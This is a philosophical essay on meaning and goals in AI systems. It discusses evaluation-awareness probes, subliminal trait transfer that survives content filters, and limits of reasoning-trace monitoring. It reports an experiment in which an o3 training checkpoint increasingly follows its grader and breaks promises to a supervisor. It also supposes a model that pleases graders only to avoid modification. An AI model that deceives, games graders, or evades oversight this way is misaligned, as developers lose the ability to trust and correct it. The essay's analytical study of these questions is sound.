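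The choice between these standards matters most when an auditor wants to know whether a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader look for signs of this belief in the verbalizer's text at 50 random points in each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the grader found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the activations towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. The researchers conclude that the verbalizer detects awareness that the model doesn't express, although nobody can observe the model's belief directly.

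As Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. In one control, the grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The text in those two cases may have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know which tests look unrealistic, and "the model suspects a test" could be a good description for that purpose. Someone who thinks the state has semantic content needs to find cases in which the state is wrong. If a real request looked like a test, and the model behaved as it does in tests until researchers changed the state, that would be better evidence that the state represents *this is a test*.

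## Signals that change a model but say nothing to a reader

People can read the text that a model writes or trains on, so text is much easier to inspect than activations. But two lines of research show that a text can change a model's behaviour even when human readers see nothing relevant in it.

Calling such text "non-semantic" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest claim is that the text has no relevant meaning in English. Another is that it carries information that a second model can use, much as smoke carries information about fire. The strongest is that the text has content for the model, so that it means something to the model that it doesn't mean to us.

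### Preferences passed through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, then ask it to continue lists such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711" with up to ten more numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, to give the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

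How often a student picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. When training could adjust every weight freely, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When training was limited to a rank-1 adapter, a very simple kind of change to the weights, the student named the cat 87% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect exists only because researchers use adapters of this kind. That seems to be wrong, since Feng and colleagues produced a strong effect without adapters by using 500,000 sequences.

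Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on wording unrelated to animals. Using an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT," they trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen.

Still, students can acquire more than a habit of writing one word. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student to interpret prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often. According to Nature Asia, Cloud's team acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass between models too. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions, and a student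 trained on its answers got better at counting them. In one setup, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives evidence against the idea that the numbers contain a code people could learn to read. In such a code, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, which should drown out learned associations like the one between cats and nine. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They infer that accidental connections in the weights play a large part, though they tried only one version of the noise test.

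### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect through how training changes a network's weights. In a toy example, a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its tendency to write a certain number is *a* + *b*, and its preference for cats is *b*. To make the teacher prefer cats, we raise *b* to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. We then train the student, which also starts with both weights at 0, only to match the teacher's numbers. Raising either weight helps equally, so training raises both to 0.5. The student's preference for cats is now 0.5, although there was nothing about cats in its training data.

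In a different network, the liking for cats might be *a* − *b*. The same training would raise both weights to 0.5, but the liking for cats would stay at 0.

The general argument is similar. Let *d* be the teacher's change in weights, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs shift by about *Jd*. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

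*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about, which is why removing every mention of cats doesn't block the effect. The argument doesn't determine how strong the effect will be.

A shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) looked at students whose probability of naming the teacher's animal rose more than that of any student in a control group. The median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model. It was 6.0 points when they shared starting weights but had seen their original training text in a different order, and 0.8 when both the weights and the order differed. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* didn't transfer to a student built on a different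 model, although that model could learn to count letters from direct training.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to a single direction in the activations. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the activations on average, and found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

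On their account, the shift has effects any reader would notice, such as mentions of cats, and effects peculiar to the model, such as slightly different choices of number. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the numbers. A student model of the same kind can match those numbers by adopting the same shift, but in a different kind of model, a preference for cats may go with quite different numbers.

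### Whether the numbers mean anything to a model

The number lists carry information about the teacher. A typewriter with a chipped letter leaves the same mark on everything it types, so a detective can identify the machine from a love letter or a shopping list. In the same way, a number list can be evidence of the teacher's preference without being about that preference.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the preference in English. They kept the model's weights fixed and replaced its instruction with adjustable numbers, which they tuned to maximize the probability of the teacher's lists. Then they prompted the same model to state its instruction, and kept the sentences that best predicted the lists. The resulting text named the preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they gave another language model examples from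 the lists and prompted it to propose instructions, it did not name the animal in any of 20 runs.

Some of the information may be very crude. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, the random lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect. In four OLMo models, they retained 5% to 36%, so order and context evidently matter more in those models.

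This doesn't show that the lists have content for the model. If they worked like a message, a model should be able to learn something about the trait by reading them. But Hadley and Gultepe note that when Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt, the model couldn't identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe also found no sign of the animal in an unbiased model's activations as it read such lists. The lists had their effect only when researchers used them to change the weights.

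It is also hard to say what would make a list false. Tang and colleagues' random lists gave students a preference even though no model with that preference had written them, and nobody would call those lists mistaken. The instructions Hu and colleagues recovered can be wrong about the teacher, but they are English sentences inferred from the lists. So the experiments support the claim that the numbers carry usable information without having any relevant meaning in English, but not the claim that they have content.

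The direction that Blank and colleagues found in the trained student might represent something about cats, if it already did so in the original model. But the student's training strengthened the direction because it helped predict numbers. A teleosemanticist who looked only at this last stage of training would have no reason to say that the direction is about cats.

### Reasoning steps for the wrong maze

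The other line of research concerns the text a model writes before it answers. When it contains "aha" or "let me check," people naturally read it as a record of thinking. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod et al., 2025) uses a task in which a program can check every step.

The task is to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A standard search algorithm called A\* gives each square a score,

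*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores from the square with the lowest score. The researchers had A\* write down every square it considered, with its coordinates and the values of *g* and *h*.

They then trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the mazes and the correct paths. Another saw the correct search steps before each path. For a third, they shuffled the steps between mazes, so that each correct path followed the steps for some other maze. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen3-8B, which had already trained on ordinary text. All the models in this table learned from mazes made by one method, and the "new type" of maze has longer corridors and fewer branches. The figures are the percentage of mazes solved:

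| Training data | Small model, familiar type | Small model, new type | Qwen3-8B, familiar type | Qwen3-8B, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct steps and paths | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped steps and paths | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The small model gained as much from the wrong steps as from the right ones. At test time it wrote its own steps before each path, and none of these sequences was a valid search of the maze it was given. On a more cave-like kind of maze, swapped steps did much better than correct ones, at 89.1% against 56.2%. They also did better when the researchers repeated that comparison from new starting weights.

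Even a model trained on correct steps can reach correct answers through invalid ones. In the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised this model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The swapped steps accurately describe a search of another maze, so they aren't meaningless. But because the researchers paired them with mazes at random, they carry no information about the maze the model has to solve. They therefore fail even the test of carrying information, which the teacher's numbers pass.

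Their benefit must come from somewhere else. Writing more tokens gives a network more rounds of calculation, and it can use the activations from those rounds later even if the tokens are irrelevant. A small model might also learn about grids in general from many searches. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when they swapped some steps and recovered when they swapped them all.

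The results for Qwen3-8B are less striking. Valmeekam and colleagues consider them largely consistent with the others because training with swapped steps greatly improved the model, which originally solved only 1.3% of the familiar mazes. But training on paths alone improved it just as much, so the swapped steps added nothing. On the new type of maze, correct steps helped a great deal.

### When the steps do matter

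In arithmetic, the content of the steps seems to matter more than the wording. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on accuracy. It also reports that models did better at multiplying two five-digit numbers when the intermediate results were replaced with invented tokens, each standing for a whole number. With these tokens, they did worse than with ordinary steps on another kind of problem that involved storing larger numbers.

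An invented token has no meaning in English, but it may well have content for the model. Suppose a model is working out 43 × 12 and needs to use such a token to store 430, the result of 43 × 10. If it stores 340, adds 86 (43 × 2) and answers 426 instead of 516, the obvious explanation is that the stored result was wrong. A token that can be wrong in this way has ordinary semantic content, even if no person can read it.

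*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from "reasoning text," which is the same tokens read as English. It recommends treating the tokens as a way for the model to carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, which leaves open whether the English reading is accurate.

### Testing what a text does

Reading a text for its ordinary meaning doesn't reveal everything it does to a model, so filters that look for unwanted topics can fail. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. A second model, told what to look for, removed answers that showed even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers acquired it anyway, including students built on different models. Later work found faint traces in the answers that people and models could often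 spot, so closer reading would have helped there, though it wouldn't help with lists of numbers.

A biased model doesn't even have to write the data. A method called logit-linear selection starts with pairs of existing answers, one preferred and one rejected, and scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" favours the preferred answer. If the instruction raises the odds of that answer from 2:1 to 3:1, the score is

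log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41

Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a model the preference, although whoever wrote the answers may never have been thinking about owls.

A more reliable check is to train a student on the data and compare it with a student trained on similar data from an unbiased source. Feng and colleagues point out that the check should account for how developers will use the data, since the same lists of numbers can have almost no effect under one training method and a large effect under another. Recording which model produced the data also helps, because the risk from such lists is greatest when the student is a copy of the teacher.

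Kambhampati's group is also sceptical about monitoring models by reading their reasoning. *Position* (2025) calls it ironic that researchers ask developers to keep reasoning readable just as more of them realise that it may have no interpretable meaning. The maze experiments show that reasoning can help a model without being a valid account of how it reached its answer. But they don't show that a large model's reasoning is uninformative, and the arithmetic results suggest that some written steps help produce the answer. A monitor can test a particular step by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

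## What it takes for an AI system to have a goal

People who monitor a model's reasoning usually want to know what it is trying to do. The question is hard partly because "the model has goal G" can mean three things:

- The model steers towards G. If something knocks it off course, it adjusts what it does and still reaches G.
- Its designers or its training selected it for bringing G about.
- It contains a directive representation of G, a state that represents G as something to bring about, and this state guides its choices.

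We can call these a steering goal, a selected goal and a represented goal. One system can have a different goal in each sense.

### A thermostat, a game and a coding agent

If someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat set to 70°F, the thermostat turns on the heating until the room is back at 70°F. Keeping the room at 70°F is its steering goal. It is also its selected goal, because its makers chose the design for keeping rooms at the set temperature. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats the room only when the room is too warm, its selected goal stays the same, but it now steers the room away from the set temperature.

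Whether a thermostat has a represented goal is more controversial. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks it plausibly represents that the room is at 60°F and has the goal that the room be at 70°F. Facchin would deny that it represents anything.

Training can also make the steering goal differ from the selected goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training selected it for getting coins, but it steers towards the right. It may have a state that represents the end of the level as its destination, or it may only have a habit of moving right.

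*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent trained with a reward may not adopt the reward as its own goal. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar mistake, inferring that a language model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. Its represented goal might be to fix the program, to get the tests to pass or to get a high score from whoever checks its work. An agent with either of the last two goals might delete a difficult test.

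| System | Steering goal | Selected goal | Possible represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 70°F | A room at 70°F | A room at the set temperature | A room at 70°F, or none |
| Game-playing agent | The right-hand end of the level | The coin | The end of the level, or none |
| Coding agent | Passing tests | High scores in training | A working program, passing tests or a high score |

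Only a represented goal needs semantic content, which is the condition that would fulfil it. Causes and feedback can explain steering, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar, and history can explain selection, as with the heart. Hutto and Myin's contentless targets are selected goals in this sense.

### Commands and triggers

A state that merely causes an action is easy to mistake for one that represents a goal. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls a state that merely causes an action a trigger. For example, when a nerve cell running from the spinal cord to a muscle fires, the muscle contracts, and we can explain this without saying that the firing represents a command to contract.

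Ward's main contrast is with the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that helps prepare movements. The same activity there can make a monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, and adjust its grip if the object is slippery. Saying that the activity represents grasping helps explain how the monkey gets the same result through different movements.

On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to bring about a particular outcome through different behaviours, and its contribution to that outcome must be specific, in that small changes to the state make small changes to the outcome. A state that has only ever produced one grasp still meets the first condition if it would produce another after the monkey lost a finger. Parts of the cerebellum keep the body balanced while someone throws a ball,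 but they don't represent throwing, because they do the same for many other actions.

Ward compares this with a proposal she attributes to Carolyn Price, that a movement needs a represented goal if it serves different functions on different occasions. A bacterium's tail may move it towards food at one time and away from danger at another. Ward objects that a very simple mechanism could do both without representing anything, so we also have to look at what happens inside the system.

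Ward's own account depends on how we count behaviours. A heart can circulate blood by beating 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are different behaviours, the heart seems to represent the goal of circulating blood. Ward suggests that the purpose of an explanation might settle which differences matter, but admits that a state could then be a representation in one context and not in another. She also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, but accepts that this might be circular.

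A thermostat that controls both a heater and an air conditioner is a harder case than the heart. The same setting leads to heating in January and cooling in July, and raising it by one degree makes the room about one degree warmer. Ward discusses a similar device, the Watt governor, whose spinning arms open and close a valve to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. She denies that the angle of the arms represents the valve's opening, because the arms can move the valve in only one way. That reason doesn't apply to the thermostat's setting, which can affect the temperature in two ways. Unless heating and cooling count as one behaviour, Ward's account seems to imply that the setting is a very simple represented goal.

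That may be acceptable, since her account is about what makes a state work as a representation, not what gives it its content. Suppose the monkey's premotor activity sometimes makes the monkey knock over a cup. To call this a failure to grasp the cup, we need a reason why the state's content isn't *grasp it or knock it over*. This is the disjunction problem for commands. Ward notes that a teleosemanticist could adapt her account by requiring that the state have the function of bringing the outcome about. The function the state was selected for would then determine what the goal is, and flexibility would show that the state works as a goal.

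### Goals that fit together

A system may have several represented goals that conflict. Suppose an AI travel agent prioritizes price at one moment and speed at the next. It books a cheap flight, pays $50 to switch to a faster one, and then pays another $50 to switch back. Each choice makes sense given the goal behind it, but the customer ends up with the original flight and has lost $100.

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea argues that mechanisms that keep a system from undoing its own work are part of what makes it an agent. He contrasts two ways of attributing goals. Instrumentalists, such as Daniel Dennett, attribute goals when doing so makes sense of a pattern of behaviour. This builds in some coherence, because a system that constantly undid its own work would have no such pattern. Realists attribute goals based on actual internal representations. Since a realist can identify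 each representation separately, nothing guarantees that they fit together, so Shea thinks realists should add coherence as a requirement.

The requirement matters more for sophisticated systems. A thermostat with one setting has nothing to trade off, but a person at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of their friends. Shea thinks an agent needs to weigh such goals in a fairly stable way, or it will have trouble achieving any of them.

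People are often incoherent too, so perfect consistency is too much to demand. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and says that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its goals consistent. But his argument concerns agency, not whether a system has goals. The travel agent really has the goal of a cheap flight when it makes its first booking.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that language-model agents are coherent enough for people to treat them as normal agents. They argue that these agents inherit their underlying models' problems, such as making things up and behaving unpredictably. Their argument is a reason not to assume that an agent will still be pursuing a user's goal after hours of work, though newer agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

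### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They say that nearly every theory explains these in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act or both, so they look for evidence of each.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet five conditions taken from rival theories of representation: their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure whether the models have dispositions to act. The models' play in strategic games suggests that they can form plans, but it remains unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

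A sceptic could object that the evidence for the five conditions comes from different models, so it doesn't show that any single state meets them all. A bigger gap for the question of goals is that most of the evidence concerns states that represent how things are, which a system can have without having any goals. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to represent the board, but it learned from random games, so nothing in its training favoured winning moves.

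Models' answers about what they want may not be good evidence of their goals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested models on writing tasks framed as competitions with various outcomes. Models did not write better for outcomes they had said they preferred. They did write better essays and grant abstracts when the prompt called them "world-class" instead of "skilled." So a model's effort can vary, but its stated preferences may not affect it.

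Patrick Butlin separates whether a system is an agent from whether it has desires. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, his test for agency has two requirements. The system must be able to produce outputs that we can explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning how much a step helps to reach a later goal. It must also have learned this sensitivity by changing in response to information about its goals. A thermostat fails the test because its designers supplied everything it needs to succeed.

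Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples of correct outputs, while in reinforcement learning it tries actions and learns from rewards. Butlin's reason is that programs of the second kind learn to use the effects of their outputs on what happens next. A chess program trained this way, for example, may learn to sacrifice its queen because this leads to a win ten moves later.

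Suppose, though, that developers use supervised learning to train a second program to copy the first one's moves. The second program may play the same sacrifices in the same positions, but only the first is an agent on Butlin's view. This distinction seems reasonable if we want to explain why the programs play a sacrifice, since the first program discovered it and the second copied it. The distinction is less helpful to an opponent who wants to predict either program's next move.

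An agent in Butlin's sense may still have no desires. In an abstract on PhilPeople, he distinguishes desires from basic drives and concludes that hunger is not a desire. Reinforcement learning might similarly give an AI system a strong tendency to take certain actions without any representation of what those actions are for. In another abstract, he questions whether language agents are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. Language agents trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks have a better claim to be agents.

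### Reading goals from the inside

If a model represents its goals internally, researchers might be able to find them in its activations. Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as *there is a war*, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. His long-term aim is "thought logging," a running record of a system's most important attitudes.

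To identify a model's goal, we need to know which proposition it represents, not just which concepts are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. We also need to know the model's attitude toward the proposition. A model that represents that members of some group are often refused loans may believe this, want it, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

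Whether an internal state is a goal or a belief should show up in how the model uses it. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a coding agent's activations that seems to mean *the tests pass*. If the pattern is a belief, strengthening it should make the agent stop working and report success, whereas strengthening a goal should make the agent keep working and try another method when the first one fails. Ward's account suggests looking for the second effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

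Chalmers compares his programme to a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's version allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour. Researchers who can read and change a model's activations are closer to the situation Lewis described, but there are several reasons to expect that they will have difficulty.

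Labels for what a probe detects can be wrong. Probes that seemed to detect truth failed on negated sentences, and a probe for goals might similarly detect that a model is reading about a goal rather than that it has one. A log of activations would also miss a goal that had not yet become active. Chalmers says that an attitude can be stored in a model's weights and become active only in certain circumstances, just as a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep.

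A third worry is that Chalmers requires too little for a system to have a goal. He uses "goal" broadly enough to include thermostats, partly to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. This is a sensible way to get research started, but a log that listed every feedback loop as a goal would be very long and not very informative. Egan would add that the log's entries are only glosses, however well they predict the model's choices.

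### A model that follows its grader

Goals are especially hard to identify when several lead to the same behaviour. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is to get a high score will act alike whenever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to distinguish these goals. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

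*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains that telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well. Models may realise they are being tested. One model chose the style that users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. For each belief they wanted to instil, they used a language model to write roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. Some claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards "list comprehensions," a way of building a list in one line of Python. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, never how an AI model had behaved, so the models being trained had no behaviour to imitate.

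In early trials, the team instilled one preference at a time, but this gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. So the team trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the two copies write list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

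log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers used log-odds because a difference in percentages has little room to grow when a model almost always or almost never writes list comprehensions to begin with.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They trained two copies of each checkpoint for every combination of feature and pairing, which made 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 models per checkpoint.

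Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader increased during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, which suggests that later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the others.

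The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other version they wanted the opposite. The test was a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise:

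| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The effect is also much larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one in a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They had trained three versions of an open model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour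 from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### Which kind of goal the experiment supports

The selected goal can't explain the difference between the two o3 checkpoints, because the same kind of training had selected both for high scores. Steering describes the late checkpoint's behaviour better, because that checkpoint shifted towards whatever the grader rewarded according to the documents, even when this meant writing different code or keeping a promise it would otherwise have broken.

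This pattern also fits Ward's account of a directive representation, since a single aim, to do what the grader rewards, leads to different behaviours as beliefs about the grader change. The researchers' documents were deliberately false, so a copy that switched to loops to earn more reward wouldn't have received any more from a real grader. The natural explanation for the switch is that the copy had a false belief about what the grader rewards. So the experiment supports a represented goal, with ordinary semantic content, more strongly than it supports mere steering.

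This evidence doesn't prove that a state inside the model represents the goal, because the researchers did not look for one. Reinforcement learning might only have made text about graders easier for the model to recall, so that it followed whichever preference it recalled. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership demanded honesty, reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise. Recall alone does not easily explain this, though the researchers chose the example by hand.

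Højmark and colleagues cite limited evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5's activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A similar intervention on the late o3 checkpoint would be a good next step. The result would be especially informative if the intervention stopped the model from following the grader in both its coding style and its promises.

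Even then, the exact goal would be uncertain. The model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these possibilities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking but carry different risks.

### Predicting harm and identifying aims

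Developers can predict some harmful behaviour without settling what it takes for an AI system to have a goal. If a coding agent breaks its promises in 87% of tests, they have good reason not to trust its promises in similar work. They can also block one route to an outcome and see whether the agent finds another. Both tests concern steering, so neither requires the agent to have semantic content. The system also doesn't have to be coherent enough to count as an agent in Shea's sense, because a system that keeps changing its aims can still delete someone's files.

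Past behaviour is not always enough for developers to predict what a model will do in circumstances they haven't tested. Suppose three models have all behaved well so far. The first has the goal of helping its users, the second has the goal of getting its grader's approval, and the third has the goal of avoiding modification and treats approval as a means to that. If the third model concludes that nobody can modify it any more, it has no further reason to please its grader, while the first still has a reason to help. Their past behaviour doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, developers need to know what would fulfil each model's goal, which is a question about semantic content.

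Further training may hide the difference. If developers penalise broken promises, a model may come to care about keeping its word. But a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders now punish broken promises, and keep breaking them when it believes no grader is checking. The rate of broken promises in graded tests would fall in both cases.

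## Whether understanding needs semantic content

A model that keeps its promises only when it believes a grader is checking seems to understand what a promise is. The philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely because of the program it runs. In a thought experiment he published in 1980, Searle is alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rulebook prescribes. His answers convince the people outside that a Chinese speaker is in the room, but he doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

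A computer does nothing that the man in the room doesn't do. So if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, Searle concluded, it doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he gave a more general version in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape and not their meaning.
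2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Form by itself isn't enough for semantic content.
4. So running a program isn't by itself enough for a mind.

The Chinese Room is meant to support the claim that form isn't enough.

### Which premise to deny

Many of Searle's critics accept that minds have semantic contents but dispute the rest of his argument. David Chalmers parodied it by arguing that following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake, because recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form isn't enough for crumbliness. The mistake is to treat a running program as only a text, when it is a physical process with causes and effects that a text alone doesn't have.

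Others say that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand. The philosopher David Cole points out that the answers in Chinese wouldn't reflect Searle's memories or opinions, or give his height if someone asked, "How tall are you?" If anyone understands the conversation, it is someone other than Searle. Searle's failure to understand therefore doesn't rule out understanding by someone else, though Cole's reply doesn't establish it.

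A defender of non-semantic meaning would more naturally deny that minds must have semantic content. Hutto and Myin deny this about frogs' minds. If they are right, a program's lack of semantic content can't be what stops it from giving a robot a mind like a frog's.

This does little to help with Chinese. Someone who understands the Chinese for "the shop is shut" knows how things must be at the shop for the sentence to be true. Even Hutto and Myin think that language involves content. A bolder defender could say that understanding Chinese also requires only non-semantic meaning, but the man in the room already has plenty of that. His rulebook carries information about how Chinese speakers use their characters, and he exploits its structure. He has a target, which is to pass out the right shapes. If he gets paid for each answer, the characters even matter to him. He still can't tell from any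 of this which characters mean "hamburger", so anyone who calls it understanding is using the word in a different sense.

### Meaning from inferential links

Conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986, holds that a word's meaning comes from its links to other words and thoughts. For example, someone who accepts "it's cold" and "it's wet" can infer "it's cold and wet", and from that sentence can infer either part. On this theory, a word or mental state means *and* because people use it in these inferences. Similarly, a state means *hamburger* partly because it leads to the thoughts that the thing is food and that someone cooked it.

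Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in 2022. Millière and Buckner explain that Piantadosi and Hill considered reference to things in the world less important than it seems, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without clearly referring to anything. People's writing is full of evidence about how such concepts are connected, so a model could learn the connections from text.

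Many philosophers count this as a theory of semantic content, although it sounds like meaning without such content. If a state has the inferential role of "and", a thought that uses it to join two others is true exactly when both of them are true. The role determines truth conditions here, as biological function does in teleosemantics. Block himself was unsure whether a conceptual role is a content or only helps to determine one. "Perpetual motion machine" is also a poor example of meaning without truth. It refers to nothing, but we know what such a machine would have to do, which is why "there are no perpetual motion machines" can be true.

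Someone could still insist that meaning consists only of the links and has nothing to do with truth. That would be a real theory of non-semantic meaning, but it faces two objections, which also apply to the ordinary version.

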